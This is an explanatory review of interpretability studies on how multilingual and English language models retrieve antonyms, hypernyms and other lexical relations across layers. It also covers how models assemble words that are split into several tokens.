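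Many words also have several good translations, and the translators had little context beyond the relation and the other words in the set. In the languages where several people translated the same sample, their agreement ranged from 0.48 for Slovene to 0.97 for Romanian, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Grammar causes further problems. In a direct Croatian translation of "man is to woman", the word for woman, *žena*, must become *ženi*. Gromann and colleagues couldn't make such changes automatically, so they reworded the template to keep the words in their basic form. Gender creates a similar problem for opposites. The French for *big* is *grand* or *grande*, depending on the noun, and *grande* would count as wrong if the list of answers contained only *grand*.

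The same label can even cover a different relation in another language. For Mandarin, Mickus and colleagues filled the set of exact synonyms with short and long forms of the same word, such as *yǒng* and *yǒnggǎn*, which both mean "brave". The long form contains the short one, so a model could match them by spelling. If synonyms peaked earlier in Mandarin than in French, this difference in the word pairs could be the reason.

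Humans score surprisingly low on the relations between word meanings in MATS. Two trained linguists per language each completed three analogies for every relation. Their answers matched a listed answer 49% of the time on average, compared with 92% for inflections. The two linguists gave the same answer only 30% of the time. Some of these items are debatable, including one that requires a kilogram to be part of a tonne in the way a petal is part of a flower. Each person did only about 30 items of this kind, so the differences between languages are rough, but a low score clearly doesn't always mean that a model lacks the knowledge.

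### Hypernyms do well, antonyms don't

Gromann and colleagues tested models on analogies such as "*anaconda* is to *snake* as *ant* is to", where *insect* is correct. Their summary reports an advantage for hypernymy and antonymy, but the detailed results for mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, support only the advantage for hypernymy. The table shows mBERT's accuracy when the prompt began with five complete analogies.

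| Relation | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms of animals | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Other hypernyms | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Hyponyms | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Parts | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Exact synonyms | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Gradable antonyms | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
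| Binary antonyms | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The hypernym scores probably overstate the model's ability, because one general answer can be right for many source words, whereas antonyms need a different answer each time. Every source word in the first set is an animal, so a model that always answered *animal* would nearly always be right, and the five examples encourage that kind of answer. The second set also accepts some very general answers. In the French part of MATS, for example, *objet* (object) is an accepted hypernym of *bureau* (desk).

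In the English sentence-completion tests, where the prompts named the relation, models did best on antonyms. In these analogies, the model has to work out the relation from examples, and antonyms rank near the bottom. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the task but changes fairly little across these five languages.

Gromann and colleagues also tested BLOOM, a 2022 model that generates text from left to right, giving it no complete examples in the prompt. It scored highest on hypernyms of animals in every language. Its average score over all ten relations was 0.41 in English, 0.36 in Portuguese and 0.35 in French, but only 0.12 in Bambara and 0.11 in Hebrew. Gaps this large could distort comparisons of layer depth between languages, just as they can between relations.

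Analogies that mixed two languages were harder still. For a prompt like "*apple* is to *fruit* as *manzana* es como", the answer had to be the exact Spanish translation, *fruta*. With five examples, mBERT got 22% right from Croatian to Slovene, 12% from English to French and 0.1% from English to Greek. The task tests both translation and the relation, so a failure could come from either.

### Layer groups in mBERT

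Mickus and colleagues also compared groups of layers in mBERT, which has 12. They averaged each word's vectors over ten sentences and then solved analogies by arithmetic. For *hot* is to *cold* as *big* is to what, the method picks the word whose vector points most nearly in the direction of

*v*(*big*) + *v*(*cold*) − *v*(*hot*)

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten relations between word meanings.

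| Layers | English | German | French | Italian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 to 8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 9 to 12 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The top group did best in all of these languages, and in Dutch and Spanish too, but the scores were tiny. When the researchers gave mBERT the analogies as prompts with the words in quotation marks, it got 17–22% right in the European languages and 5% in Mandarin. The arithmetic therefore misses most of what the model can do, perhaps because it assumes that every pair in a relation differs by the same vector. That can't be true of opposites, as Todd and colleagues showed with *big* and *small*.

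The pattern also depends on the input. When the researchers gave mBERT each word without a sentence, layers 5 to 8 did best for English and German. The results also pool ten relations, so they wouldn't show a difference between antonyms and part-whole pairs.

In German, four versions of the analogy prompt without quotation marks scored between 8% and 16%. Translating a prompt also changes its wording, so a difference of this size between two languages may come from the wording rather than the languages.

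### Facts in eleven languages

The evidence about depth is much better for ordinary facts, such as the capitals of countries. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeats the classic English experiments in English and ten other languages. Two of the three models tested, XGLM (32 layers) and EuroLLM (42 layers), generate text from left to right. The third, mT5, has a 24-layer encoder that processes the prompt and a 24-layer decoder that generates the answer.

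They tested only facts that a model could complete correctly. This left EuroLLM with 2,332 facts in English, 1,790 in Arabic and 308 in Korean, and they dropped languages with too few facts. The English account of recall carried over only in part:

| English account | Multilingual models |
|---|---|
| Early MLPs matter at the last token of the subject | True of EuroLLM and, throughout the encoder, of mT5, but not of XGLM |
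| Information about the relation reaches the final position before the subject's | The subject's arrives late in all three models, but the other words matter in late layers as well as early ones |
| Attention extracts the answer | Mostly true of mT5, but late MLPs also extract answers in XGLM and EuroLLM |

XGLM lacked the early MLP effect even in English, so the exception probably has more to do with the model than with the language. The general patterns were also fairly similar across languages within each model.

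The main addition in the multilingual models is the role of the late MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs near the end of the network helped recover a fact, but restoring MLP outputs there did not. In the multilingual models, both helped. The MLPs might only have been strengthening an answer that attention had already extracted, so Fierro and colleagues counted the cases where an MLP's contribution had the right answer as its top token and no earlier attention layer's did. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs extracted the answer in most languages, while attention dominated in English. Someone who tested these models only in English could easily underestimate the role of the late MLPs.

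### Relation, then language, then answer

To find out where language comes in, Fierro and colleagues took the vector at the end of an English prompt and put it into a prompt in another language, at the same layer. Two of their combinations are especially informative:

| English prompt | Prompt that receives its final vector | Frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | *París*, in middle layers |
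| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | *Berlin*, in later layers |

In the first case, the model names a capital in Spanish, so the vector carries the relation but does not yet determine the language. In the second, the model gives Germany's capital in English (*Berlin*, where Spanish has *Berlín*), so by then the vector determines both the relation and the language, but not the country.

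In XGLM and EuroLLM, the final vector therefore takes on the relation first, then the language and then the answer. Agarwal found the same order for relation and subject in English, and these results add a language step between them. In mT5, relation and language arrive at about the same time, between layers 15 and 21 of the decoder. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because mT5's decoder can access the finished encoding of the prompt at every layer, so it does not need to retrieve one piece of information early.

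The order may also depend on the task. According to Fierro and colleagues, Dumas and others found in 2024 that models translating a word determine the output language before the concept. The instruction in a translation task includes the output language, so the language may be the equivalent of the relation.

The French prompt "Le contraire de petit est" might follow the same three steps, but Fierro and colleagues didn't test any lexical relations. They also took the vector only from English, and patching from Arabic into Korean could give different results.

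### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Only one study has examined a lexical relation across languages in detail. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same prompt about the word *small* in English, French and Chinese, each version ending in an opening quotation mark, and traced which features contributed to the answer.

In each language, features for smallness become active in early layers at the word *small*, *petit* or *xiǎo*. At the final position, features in the first few layers identify the language from cues such as the quotation mark, and antonym features become active in the middle layers. The model then activates features for largeness and, finally, features that promote the right word in the language of the prompt. The smallness, antonym and largeness features are mostly shared across the three languages, but the early language features and the last output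 features are not.

The researchers checked this by exchanging one part at a time:

- They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of *small* in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the smallness features with heat features from an English prompt about *hot*. The model gave the opposite of *hot*, again in the right language.
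- They replaced the early language features with those for another language, and the model gave the opposite of *small* in the new language.

These exchanges are much stronger evidence than a similarity between vectors, because features from English worked inside French and Chinese prompts. They are also consistent with Opiełka and colleagues' finding that function vectors for antonyms are similar in English and French.

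The match between languages was incomplete. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified diagrams. The synonym features also had to be amplified to about six times their normal strength, so the experiment is better evidence of what they can do than of their usual role.

The shared largeness features promote the English word more directly than the French and Chinese words, which rely more on language-specific output features. The researchers describe English as the default output.

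The biggest gap is in the retrieval step. The antonym features seem to act on the largeness features by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, and the researchers' method does not trace changes in attention. The evidence shows that smallness and oppositeness go in and largeness comes out, but not at which layer the model makes the conversion. It also covers very few adjectives and no hypernyms or parts.

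A broader test compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. Overlap was highest in the middle of the model and lowest at the beginning and end. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Because the test used ordinary text, it supports the view that languages share features in the middle layers in general, but not that they retrieve antonyms in the same layers.

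### A shared middle without English

Training data could explain why languages share the middle layers. A model trained mostly on English might convert other languages into something like English before processing them. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. One model was trained without English, and in the others English made up between 20% and 90% of the text.

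A cross-layer transcoder is a network trained to imitate a model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. To measure how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues calculated

*H* = −Σ *p*(*l*) log *p*(*l*)

where *p*(*l*) is the share of the feature's active text samples that are in language *l*. Dividing by log 5 puts the score between 0 and 1. A feature that responds only to French scores 0, one that responds equally to French and German scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

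In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B, which the researchers did not train, showed it too. Middle layers can therefore share features across languages even when English does not dominate the training text, although features for the other languages overlapped more with English ones as the share of English text grew.

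A four-layer model had similar scores across its layers, so very small models may lack the pattern. Even the 12-layer models, with about 178 million parameters, are tiny by current standards.

A high score doesn't show where retrieval happens, however, because a feature for numerals could respond equally in all five languages without retrieving anything. The prompts that Harrasse and colleagues examined in detail mostly tested ordinary next-word prediction, such as finishing "J'ai bu une tasse" (I drank a cup). They included one kind of antonym prompt, about the opposite of *men*.

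That prompt may help explain a disagreement about when models settle the output language. In Claude, early features at the final position could change the output language. In EuroLLM and XGLM, the final vector did not determine the language until after it had determined the relation. Harrasse and colleagues found early output-language features after the quotation mark in their antonym prompt, but not consistently in other prompts. An opening quotation mark may signal more clearly than "La capital de Alemania es" that a word in a certain language comes next. The models also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

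Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the last layers that respond to at least half of all tokens in one language. When they removed one language's features and added another's, the translated answer ranked much higher, but it usually took further changes to make it the model's first choice. When they trained the models further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features in late layers changed most. This suggests that part of the weakness in those languages lies in the late steps, although they also report weak groups of middle-layer features and problems with assembling Arabic words from fragments.

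### Copying from a text in another language

In work on long documents, "retrieval" means that a model finds a fact in the prompt instead of recalling it. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of retrieval in three models by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it. A *retrieval head* is an attention head that attends most to a word in that sentence while the model writes the same word.

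Between 42% and 58% of each model's retrieval heads worked in all five languages tested, which included Swahili and Afrikaans. In a second test, Patel and colleagues put the sentence in one language, usually English, and had the model answer in another. They called heads *retrieval-transition heads* if they attended to the source word while the model wrote its translation.

The two groups of heads overlap surprisingly little. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the most prominent transition heads are mainly in layers 14 to 23, while the ordinary retrieval heads are mainly in the final layers. Only two heads were among the top 15 of both kinds for German. Another language model matched the words to their translations and made a fair number of errors when checked against human judgements, but the results were similar with a different matching model.

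Disabling 25 transition heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by an average of 37 points, compared with 20 points for disabling ordinary retrieval heads. The question and answer were in the same language, so the transition heads are apparently useful for more than translation. Language-specific processing also isn't confined to the last few layers.

None of this shows where a model recalls that *cold* is the opposite of *hot*, because the prompt always contained the answer. A head that finds *cold* in a document may play no part in recalling it from memory.

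### Translating the answer or choosing it

Two readings fit most of these results. The first is that a shared middle band retrieves the answer for every language and the late layers only express it. The exchanges in Claude support this for *small*, because largeness features appear before the model selects a word in a particular language. Patel and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Chen and others, in which larger and more multilingual models developed a core of MLP neurons shared between languages. This is consistent with a shared band, but the shared neurons could be doing something other than retrieval.

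On the second reading, the late layers help decide the answer. Fierro and colleagues' results support this reading for facts. If the final vector encoded Paris before it encoded a language, putting it into the Spanish prompt about Germany should often have produced *París*. It rarely did. The usual answer was the English *Berlin*, which means that English was fixed before the city was. Patel and colleagues also mention 2025 research by Wang and others on facts that models recall in English but get wrong in other languages. That research attributes these failures to the step from a shared concept to a word in the target language.

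The same experiment would be easy to run on antonyms. A researcher could take the final vector from "The opposite of small is" and put it into "Le contraire de chaud est" (the opposite of hot is), one layer at a time. If the model answered *grand*, the vector would contain the concept "large" but not yet the language, as the first reading predicts. If it answered *cold*, the vector would contain the relation and the language but not yet the opposite. Mickus, Gromann, Fierro, Harrasse, Patel and their colleagues did not run this test, and neither they nor Anthropic's researchers compared antonyms, hypernyms and parts layer by layer across languages.

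For now, the second reading seems more likely for opposites, at least in a weak form, because a concept alone often isn't enough to pick out the word. In English, for example, *large* and *big* have different canonical opposites, and French has both *grand* and *gros* for "big". A feature for largeness doesn't determine which word to use, so some later or parallel step must take account of the language's conventions.

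The choice of target word can also create a false difference in depth. Harrasse and colleagues describe earlier work by Wendler and others, who converted middle-layer vectors into words and found that English words appeared before words in the target language. Suppose a model represents largeness by layer 15 but does not favour *grand* until layer 25. A researcher who tracks *big* in English and *grand* in French could conclude that French antonyms are ten layers deeper, even if the model finds the concept at the same layer in both languages. Tracking both words in both prompts would show whether the French delay comes from finding the opposite or from putting it into French.

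## Words split into several tokens

Many experiments on lexical relations use only words that the model handles as a single token. Other words are split into several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can retrieve anything about the whole word. This can take two layers or more than a dozen, depending on the model. Whether it also delays retrieving an opposite or a hypernym can only be inferred, because the relevant studies did not compare whole and split versions of the same word on such a task.

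### Why the pieces come first

A tokeniser's vocabulary consists mostly of letter sequences that are frequent in text. Common words get a token of their own, and the tokeniser breaks rarer ones into pieces that may have little to do with their meaning. Suppose a vocabulary lacks *unhappy*, *seahorse* and *mudguard*:

| Relation | Prompt | Pieces | Answer suggested by the last piece | Correct answer |
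|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | "The opposite of unhappy is" | *un*, *happy* | *sad* | *happy* |
| Hypernymy | "A seahorse is a kind of" | *sea*, *horse* | *mammal* | *fish* |
| Part–whole | "A mudguard is part of a" | *mud*, *guard* | *team* | *bicycle* |

When *seahorse* is split into *sea* and *horse*, the model starts with only the vector for *horse* at the second position. The MLPs there cannot use *sea* until attention has moved information from that token. A lookup at *sea* would not help either, because the word could still be *seaweed*. The model might also wait until the end of the prompt to combine the two tokens. For a single-token word, the lookup could begin in the first MLP.

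Splitting can also make an item easier. If *unhappy* is split into *un* and *happy*, its opposite is already in the prompt, so a model could answer by copying.

Researchers call the assembly of words from tokens detokenisation. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2024, Feucht and colleagues found that the last token of a multi-token word loses information about the preceding tokens in early layers, which they took as a sign that the model had merged the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the whole word becomes readable at its last token in early to middle layers. In their account, attention first gathers the pieces, and MLPs then retrieve a representation of the word. Neither group identified the components responsible.

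### Two stages in Llama 2

To find those components, Busigin and Pinter took English words that Llama 2 7B normally handles as one token and split them artificially. They ran the model on each word both ways, for example on *poor* and on *po* + *or*, and used the whole word's vector as a reference for the vector at the last piece. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two vectors at layer 30 of 32. They count layers from zero, so their "layer 1" is the second layer.

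Canonicity predicts behaviour fairly well. The model's most likely next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity scores, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth. *Advanced* worked well as *ad* + *vanced* but badly as *advance* + *d*. After the second split, the model predicted endings such as *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*.

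The main experiment used pairs of split words with the same last piece, one successful and one not. *Po* + *or* has a canonicity of 0.91, while *err* + *or* has 0.48. The researchers took the output of one component at *or* in the first word, put it into the second, and measured how far the final vector moved towards *poor*. The attention output from layer 1 moved the vector 53% of the way on average across 6,409 pairs. No other component at any layer had as large an effect. The patched model's top prediction matched the one for the successful word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Attention output from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

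Attention moves information between neighbouring words as well as between pieces of a word, so the researchers repeated the test on two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the same patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words. This is good evidence that layer 1 does something extra for split words. However, *cat* means much the same after *the* as after *a*. A control with phrases such as *hot dog* would test whether the mechanism is specific to pieces of words or also combines whole words into a new meaning.

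A second set of pairs had the same first piece, as in *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*. The layer 1 attention outputs were nearly identical for these pairs. Patching them closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first sends a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece. Three attention heads carry most of that signal.

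They also argue that the MLP does not look words up as discrete entries, because multiplying its output by different amounts changes canonicity smoothly. That test is weak because the multiplication happens after the MLP has computed its output, so scaling a looked-up entry could change canonicity just as smoothly.

### Longer words and other models

The pairs differed only in their first piece. The researchers then patched the full vector at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where this closed at least 80% of the gap. The table gives results for six of the twelve models tested.

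| Model | Layers | Position encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

In Llama 2, even words split into six tokens took only until layer 6. The middle tokens help by passing information along. Corrupting all of them at layer 2 reduced canonicity by 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words.

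All twelve models had both stages, but the number of layers they took varied with how a model represents word order. Rotary encoding builds the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation, and ALiBi penalises attention to distant tokens. Learned encoding gives each position in the text its own vector. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can find the previous token in one step, while models with learned positions first have to work the distance out. They have not tested this explanation. Model size and training data did not distinguish the models that needed fewer layers from those that needed more.

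The table lists the layers at which the last piece contains enough information for the rest of the model to reconstruct the word. The reconstruction itself may finish in higher layers.

Artificial splits may also be harder for a model than natural ones. A model hardly ever sees *po* + *or* in training, but it sees the pieces of *dachshund* in the same order every time the word occurs. Words that are always split have no single-token version to compare them with, so the researchers could not study them and left open whether the same mechanism applies.

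### Pooling the pieces

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, find that models do not compose meaning in any particular layer, which looks like the opposite conclusion. Their method, Constituent-Aware Pooling, replaces the vectors for the pieces of a word with one vector at a chosen layer, and the layers above process the shorter sequence. They reason that merging the pieces should do little harm if the model has already assembled the word by then.

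They tested eight models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. The models had to complete "<word> is a type of" with a hypernym, complete "<word> is a synonym of", and name a word from its definition. The pairs came from WordNet, and every answer was a single token. They pooled the vectors of a word's pieces by taking the average, the sum or the largest value in each position, or by using only the last piece's vector.

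The researchers counted only the items that a model had answered correctly without pooling, so every model started at 100% accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost when the researchers averaged the vectors within each word.

| Model | Task | Pooling at 1% of depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | hypernyms | 99 | 99 | 30 | 0 |
| | synonyms | 98 | 98 | 28 | 2 |
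| Gemma 2B | hypernyms | 99 | 91 | 80 | 11 |
| | synonyms | 100 | 97 | 61 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | hypernyms | 100 | 77 | 24 | 4 |
| | synonyms | 100 | 84 | 51 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | hypernyms | 82 | 96 | 71 | 2 |
| | synonyms | 82 | 90 | 70 | 3 |

Pooling reduced performance greatly in the lower layers and very little at the top. Neither relation was consistently more affected than the other. The definition task was affected far less, perhaps because pooling merges a smaller share of the tokens in a long definition. On that task, Llama 3 8B lost 25 points at the bottom and 6 at a quarter of its depth.

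Pooling whole phrases did even more harm. At 75% of its depth, GPT-2 Large lost 50 points on hypernyms and 67 on synonyms. Phrase pooling made the Gemma and Llama models practically unusable. Training the models on the tasks beforehand reduced the damage, mainly in later layers.

Aljaafari and colleagues infer that composition is spread across the model's layers. They attribute this to training, which directly rewards only the final prediction, so early layers can pass on details about separate tokens for later layers to combine. They also report that larger models are more fragile, but their results are mixed, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama was often more fragile than the 8-billion one.

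The tested items are a small and probably unrepresentative part of the data. Before the extra training, the eight models got only 3–11% of synonyms and 10–17% of hypernyms right, partly because the test accepts only one answer.

### Distributed meaning or unfamiliar vectors?

A model is never given averaged vectors in training, so pooling could disrupt it even if it had fully assembled the word. Aljaafari and colleagues tried to rule this out with three variants. They ran these only on the definition task and only on models given the extra training. The table shows accuracy after pooling at a quarter of the model's depth, averaged over the four ways of pooling.

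| Treatment | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 3B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool each word | 67 | 69 | 92 |
| Pool each word and restore the vector's usual magnitude | 59 | 67 | 95 |
| Pool random groups of tokens | 24 | 39 | 37 |
| Pool each word and repeat the vector at every original position | 21 | 3 | 10 |

Restoring the usual magnitude made little difference in two of the three models, so magnitude is probably not the main problem. Merging random groups of tokens did much more harm than merging the pieces of one word, as one would expect if the model already treated words partly as units. This doesn't prove the researchers' claim that the damage reflects linguistic structure and not unfamiliar vectors, because random groups may also produce stranger vectors than words do.

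The last variant suggests the opposite. Repeating a pooled vector removes no more information than using it once, yet accuracy fell by a further 46 to 83 points. A change in the form of the input can therefore make a model answer wrongly even when no information is lost. A more convincing control would train the model briefly with pooling in place. If accuracy recovered quickly, the pooled vector had kept the information and the model only needed to adapt to its new form.

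The method also seems to have merged more than the pieces of words. Word-level pooling changed answers for *get*, *voice* and *hotel*, which these models probably handle as single tokens. Pooling should have no effect on a prompt containing only single-token words. The examples print the tested word in quotation marks, so the method may have merged the marks with the word.

It may also have merged the marker that Llama and Gemma models normally place at the start of a prompt. That would help explain why the models differed so much when the researchers kept only the last vector of each group at a quarter of the depth. Llama 3 8B lost 95 points on definitions and Gemma 2B lost 89, but GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5 3B each lost less than 20. Attention heads often put a lot of weight on the first position, so deleting the marker could make a model fail even if it had assembled every word correctly.

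The improvement with depth also does not show at which layer the model combines a word's pieces. As in the patching experiments on subjects, damage at the word's position no longer matters once the information needed for the answer has reached the end of the prompt. Pooling in the top layers is therefore almost harmless, whether or not the model combined the pieces at that position.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Busigin and Pinter show that most of the necessary information reaches the last piece from the earlier ones within a few layers, at least in models with rotary encoding. Aljaafari and colleagues show that later layers still depend on the usual arrangement of tokens, but this is only weak evidence that a word's meaning stays spread across its pieces.

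### Averaging pieces and layers in six languages

Researchers who need one vector per word have often averaged the vectors of its pieces. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) always did so in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, but varied what else went into the average. They tested BERT models for English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish. Including the markers that BERT places at the start and end of an input generally lowered the scores. When they averaged the input embeddings and the first eight layers, including the markers reduced the mean word translation score over ten language pairs from 0.398 to 0.356.

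The choice of layers mattered more. Layer 1 of 12 was the best single layer for judging how similar two words are, in both English and Finnish. English scores fell from 0.51 at layer 1 to 0.36 at layer 9, and Finnish scores fell from 0.47 at layer 1 to 0.29 at layer 12. Averaging several lower layers usually beat any single layer, so Vulić and colleagues concluded that knowledge about words is concentrated in the lower layers but spread over several of them.

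Lexical relations did not show the same decline. A classifier labelled word pairs as synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, meronyms or unrelated, in English and German only. With vectors averaged over many sentences, its English score rose from 0.69 for layers up to 2 to 0.72 for layers up to 6, then stayed almost flat as higher layers were added. Random vectors scored 0.47, above the roughly 0.20 expected from guessing among five equally common labels, which suggests lexical leakage.

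Every version averaged a split word's tokens, so the results do not show which token carried the meaning or whether split words did worse than whole ones. Differences between languages could partly come from how often each tokeniser splits words.

Harrasse and colleagues describe this problem in Arabic. Their tokeniser broke many Arabic words into small fragments, even though they trained it on equal amounts of five languages. In their small models, the first layers (up to layer 3) worked largely on reassembling words. Further training on a weaker language strengthened this early assembly. Splitting also weakened the links to the groups of features that mattered most for the answer. These observations come from diagrams of individual prompts, so they are less systematic than the patching results for English. They still suggest that an Arabic antonym could become available later than an English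 one just because of its spelling.

### Later, wider or less accurate?

A test set of single-token words could miss the effects of splitting. Splitting a word into several tokens might delay retrieval, spread it over more layers, or just make the model give more wrong answers.

The evidence for lower accuracy is the most direct. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, bad splits changed the model's next-token predictions, although those predictions were not answers to questions about relations. A model that fails to recognize *median* when it is split into *media* + *n* will presumably also fail to name its hypernym. Lower confidence could then explain some of the apparent delay for split words, as with weakly known relations. Busigin and Pinter also found that a simple probe at layer 2 of Llama 2 could distinguish the most successful splits from the least successful very well. Experimenters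 could use such a probe to screen artificially split words before comparing layers.

Lookup at the word's own position probably starts later when the word is split into several tokens, but the delay should be short in models with rotary encoding. Many of the subjects that Hochman and colleagues tested were names of several tokens, so Llama 3.1 8B assembled these names and did whatever lookup happened at the subject within roughly its first five layers. There may be no delay at the end of the prompt, since Agarwal's figure of layer 20 for Llama-3-8B leaves plenty of earlier layers for assembling the word.

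The delay could be much longer in GPT-2 XL, the model used in much of the early work on recall. Information from the first piece of a three-piece word has mostly reached the last piece by layer 14. Meng and colleagues found that tracing effects at the last token of a subject were strongest at layer 15. They may therefore have partly measured the assembly of names, and if so, single-token antonyms could peak at a lower layer. The two layers may also be close by coincidence, since names like *Space Needle* consist of whole words as well as pieces.

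Averaging over words with different numbers of tokens could make retrieval look spread over more layers than it is for any single word. Suppose a lookup always takes five layers and begins as soon as the model has assembled the word. In GPT-2 XL, lookups might then occupy layers 1 to 5 for single-token words, layers 8 to 12 for two-piece words and layers 18 to 22 for four-piece words. Averaging them would produce a band from layer 1 to layer 22. In Llama 2, the same calculation gives a band from layer 1 to layer 10. Parts and rare hyponyms split more often than everyday opposites, so a mixed test set could also make part–whole retrieval look later than antonymy even if the relation itself made no difference.

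Researchers could separate the three effects by splitting words artificially. They could give a model "The opposite of poor is" twice, once with *poor* whole and once as *po* + *or*, and follow the probability of *rich* through the layers. Keeping only word pairs that the model completes correctly both ways, with similar final probabilities, would remove most of the effect of accuracy. Any remaining shift or widening would come from the split. Repeating the test with hypernyms and parts would show whether it is the same for every relation.
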